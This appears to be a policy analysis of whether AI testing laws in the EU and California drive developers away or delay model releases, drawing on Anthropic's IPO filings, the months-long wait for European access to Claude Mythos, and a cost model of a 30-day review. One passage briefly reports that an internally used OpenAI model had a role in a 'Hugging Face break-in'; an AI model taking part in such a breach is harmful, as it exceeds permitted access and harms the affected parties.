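In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI announced an office in Dublin that September and later signed the EU's Code of Practice. His warning may have been a bargaining position, or he may have changed his mind as the draft changed.

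In August 2024, OpenAI warned that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. State senator Scott Wiener replied that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither claim was tested.

Companies sometimes move because of a law. In July 2024, Elon Musk said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas. He blamed a California law on what schools tell parents about pupils' gender identity. The following month he supported SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill. Anyone who counted departures from California that year without checking the reasons could have mistaken these moves for an effect of AI regulation.

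Anthropic has kept its main offices in California since the state's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, lists a San Francisco address for them. This is weak evidence that such laws don't drive developers away, because Anthropic supported SB 53 and was already doing most of what it requires.

In November 2025, three months after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, Anthropic also announced new offices in Paris and Munich, adding to those in London, Dublin and Zurich. CNA's *AI startup Anthropic expands in Europe with offices in Paris, Munich* reports that Europe, the Middle East and Africa was the company's fastest-growing region, with annualised revenue up more than ninefold in a year. The company said its European staff would work in every part of the business, from research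 to sales. The Act did not keep Anthropic out of Europe, but the company might have hired more people there without it.

### What developers say about location

In its listing documents, Anthropic warned that future American export controls on chips "could limit where we or our partners are able to build data centers", according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue*. It also warned that immigration policies could make it harder to recruit and keep skilled staff. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the company described political opposition to data centres as more organised and coordinated than before.

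Anthropic's contracts also make a sudden move impractical. It owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of them, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Even a testing bill of $100 million a year would be small next to that. A developer choosing a site for a data centre would save far more by finding cheaper electricity than by avoiding tests.

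There is little history to show how testing laws affect where developers locate, since the EU could not enforce its duties until August 2026. Economists who have studied the similar question about environmental rules for decades have generally found that strict rules influence where some polluting firms invest, but less than factors such as wages and access to customers. Testing laws should have an even weaker effect, because a factory can escape a local pollution limit by moving, but a laboratory would still face a duty tied to its sales.

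### Products that reached Europe late or not at all

There is better evidence that regulation affects releases, but the best-known cases involve privacy and competition law.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Cause given at the time | Area of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Launched in July 2023, about two months after a wide international launch | Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information | Privacy |
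| Meta AI assistant | Meta paused the launch in June 2024 and began it in March 2025 | The same regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts | Privacy |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | Meta withheld them in 2024 | Meta blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment; press reports pointed to rules on training data | Mainly privacy |
| Apple Intelligence | Apple held it back from iPhones in 2024 and launched it in spring 2025 | Apple objected to rules on opening its systems to competitors | Competition |

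None of these companies said it had delayed a product because of a duty to test for dangerous abilities. All four cases began before August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models started to apply. A company might still have held back a product in anticipation of those duties, and Meta's complaint about unpredictability was broad enough to include the Act.

OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the EU in February 2025, almost twelve weeks after the American launch. Until then, Sora was also unavailable in the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where the AI Act does not apply, so the Act alone cannot explain the delay. Privacy rules are a more plausible cause because they are similar in all three places.

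### Meta's refusal to sign the Code

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code of Practice, PPC Land reported. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He predicted it would hold back the development and release of frontier models in Europe.

Refusing to sign was not a decision to leave, and it did not release Meta from the duty to test.

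Meta's refusal to sign the Code does not show that it objected mainly to testing, because the Code also covers copyright and transparency. Companies can sign its chapters separately. Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the testing commitments, and criticised the rest.

### Europe's wait for Claude Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, UK AISI had already tested it. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Even that agency had not been able to test the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get access until September.

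Anthropic caused the first part of the delay by limiting the preview to organisations it had selected for Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing software flaws. The partners it named were mostly American technology companies. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* points out that such staged, vetted access matches European guidance on reducing systemic risk, and that Anthropic had signed the Code. But Anthropic restricted the model worldwide and cited the danger of cyberattacks, so the match does not show that European rules were the reason.

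In the spring, White House officials rejected a plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organisations, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz*, a Hungarian article citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic needed special permission from the US government to share the model with the EU.

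After lobbying by the EU, Anthropic offered its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos in late May, and months of argument followed over the kind and extent of access (Bloomberg, in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026)). Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reports that one issue was how much access Anthropic might gain to European systems while ENISA used the model. Given its role, ENISA would have good reason to settle that before it started.

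The export order of 12 June then interrupted the talks. Two days later the Commission objected that such controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Some early testers kept the preview, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, counts ENISA among those cut off. ENISA probably lost an offer rather than a working account, since its spokesperson had said the terms were still unsettled.

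The formal controls lasted 18 days, about an eighth of the roughly five-month wait. They probably delayed Europe's access by more than 18 days, because access for foreign institutions remained uncertain after Washington eased them, according to Business Standard. On 10 September, three months after selected partners had received Mythos 5, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

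Two comparisons suggest that the EU's testing rules did not cause the wait. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA already had access to OpenAI's most advanced models under the same rules. Britain has no comparable law, yet UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 either, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Business Standard.

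The rules may even have helped ENISA get access in the end. The Commission had gained its enforcement powers less than six weeks earlier, which could have strengthened its position. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, attributed the access to "constructive engagement". ENISA appears to have obtained it by agreement, because the power to test a model comes from Article 92 and belongs to the AI Office. BDM describes ENISA's testing as an exercise of Article 55, but that article puts duties on developers.

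A government's technical skill may also affect how soon it gets a model. UK AISI published its results within six days of the announcement. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, attributes this speed to the institute's ability to hire technical experts quickly and pay them double normal civil service salaries. The EU's AI Office employed its specialists on contracts renewed yearly for up to six years. Developers benefit more from testers who can find flaws before launch, which gives them a reason to choose UK AISI.

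An unnamed EU official acknowledged that Europe could face the same problem again and said that building European technology would give it more influence, according to an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express. Stricter testing requirements would not solve the problem, because the Commission cannot make the US government allow an export.

### Keeping a model in-house

A law that applies only to released models could lead a developer to release fewer of them. The developer could use its best model to write software or design the next model, without selling access to it. thezvi interprets Anthropic's listing documents to mean that using AI to improve AI is central to the company's business plan. If that is right, a model could be very valuable to the company before it had any customers.

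This might not avoid the EU's rules, which can cover internal use if it is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. A model that wrote most of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe might be covered, while one that only helped researchers plan experiments probably would not.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume models they keep in-house fall outside the Act. She notes that the model with the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in was one OpenAI used only internally. Apollo Research also favours a broad reading, but identifies the best counterargument. The Act's scope provision refers to "placing on the market" general-purpose models but not to putting them into service, so a developer could argue that internal use does not count.

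Anthropic held back Mythos and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but neither company cited a testing law as the reason. A law that delayed releases by months but did not cover internal use would give developers more reason to use models internally without releasing them. California reduces that incentive by requiring safety frameworks to cover internal use as well.

### What a 30-day delay would cost

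The American AI Security Act would create a 30-day review in the United States. The EU has no rule requiring developers to wait 30 days before launching each new model.

Take a company with the revenue Anthropic had in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi gives as $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. If half of that third came from Europe, the company would earn about $30 million a day there. The rest of the example rests on these assumptions:

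- Training the model cost $2 billion.
- Testing costs $20 million, and the company would not otherwise have done it.
- The model stays on the market for 180 days before a newer one replaces it.
- Without the new model, the company loses 10% of its European revenue, because most customers continue to use the old one.

The delay would then cost $91 million in revenue. Testing would add $20 million, for a total of $111 million, less than 6% of the cost of training. If the company refused to launch in Europe, it would save the $20 million but lose far more in sales. The table shows how the result changes with the share of European revenue that depends on having the new model.

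| Share of European revenue lost without the new model | Cost of testing and a 30-day delay | Gain from launching late rather than not at all |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $29 million | $26 million |
| 10% | $111 million | $437 million |
| 50% | $477 million | $2.3 billion |

The cost of the rule depends mainly on this share. Doubling the cost of testing would add $20 million, while raising the share from 10% to 50% would add $365 million. The share would be high if European customers could switch immediately to a rival's new model and low if rivals had to wait too, so a delay would cost each developer less if it applied to all of them.

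The cost of training does not affect the decision to launch, because the company has already spent the money. If anything, it makes executives more eager to sell the model in as many places as they can.

These figures overstate the lost profit, because serving customers is expensive. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. If a European release were delayed, the company could use some of that computing power for customers elsewhere.

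The cost of testing matters more for a small developer. A company with European revenue of $10 million a year would earn about $4 million there in the 150 days after a delayed launch. Even if all of that depended on the new model, it would not cover a $20 million test. The company might well skip Europe unless it could test more cheaply or had already done the tests for another market. However, few companies that small train models above the EU's threshold.

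A large developer might also be tempted to sell in Europe without testing properly. The maximum EU fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so the maximum fine in 2026 would be about $138 million. Skipping a $20 million test would make financial sense if the company put its chance of the maximum fine below about one in seven. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was already about $33 billion, so the maximum fine in 2027 would be at least $990 million, and the chance would have to be below about one in fifty.

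A delay in one region also encourages staggered launches. Delaying the launch everywhere by 30 days would cost the company about $550 million, compared with $91 million for a delay only in Europe. It would probably launch in other markets first, and Europeans would get the model a month late, after users elsewhere had found some of its faults.

### Whether one jurisdiction's rules spread

Developers may follow one market's rules everywhere because running two systems costs more than running one. Scholars call this the Brussels effect when the rules come from the EU. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether it applies to AI. Christoph (2026) argues that it will be weaker than it was for data protection. Companies had to rebuild their systems to meet Europe's privacy rules, and then had no reason to maintain a weaker version elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model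 everywhere and give the full safety paperwork only to Europeans. Iradukunda (2025) had taken the opposite view, arguing that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself and that making a different model for each market would cost too much.

Each argument fits a different part of what the Code requires. The results of testing a model for cyberattack abilities hold in every country, so the developer has no reason to repeat or undo the work elsewhere. But it can easily send the report to one regulator and not another. Safeguards could apply everywhere or vary by country, because trained refusals are part of the model, while a company can switch filters on or off for each country separately.

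None of the other 19 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied has written the EU's duty to test into law. California's approach has spread further, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit the state's SB 53 with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. It may have spread more easily because it requires less of developers.

CSIS compared nine sets of rules, proposals and voluntary commitments and found that all included safety frameworks, risk assessment, risk reduction and some public disclosure. But only the modest American bills became law, and these resembled what companies were already doing. Later state bills dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Rules may therefore be similar across jurisdictions because legislators copied the industry, rather than because developers adopted the strictest law. To show a Brussels effect, researchers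 would need to find a test that developers began running only after the EU required it and that they run in every market.

### How to tell a testing rule from other causes

If the EU's duty to test delays releases, the delays should affect models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but not smaller ones. Privacy law would delay both, because it applies regardless of training compute. The delays should also be longer in the EU than in Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and they should end soon after the developer finishes testing. Researchers could check this if developers recorded when each model was ready, when testing ended, and when it launched in each region.

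If developers were limiting training compute to avoid the duties that start at 10^26 FLOP in California and New York, an unusual number of models would fall just below that figure. Current estimates of compute are too uncertain to show such a cluster reliably, and a developer might also stop below the threshold because it had run out of money or chips.

Delays with other causes can look like effects of regulation. Anthropic postponed training a new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If that model reaches Europe later than customers expected, someone comparing only the planned and actual launch dates could blame the AI Act.
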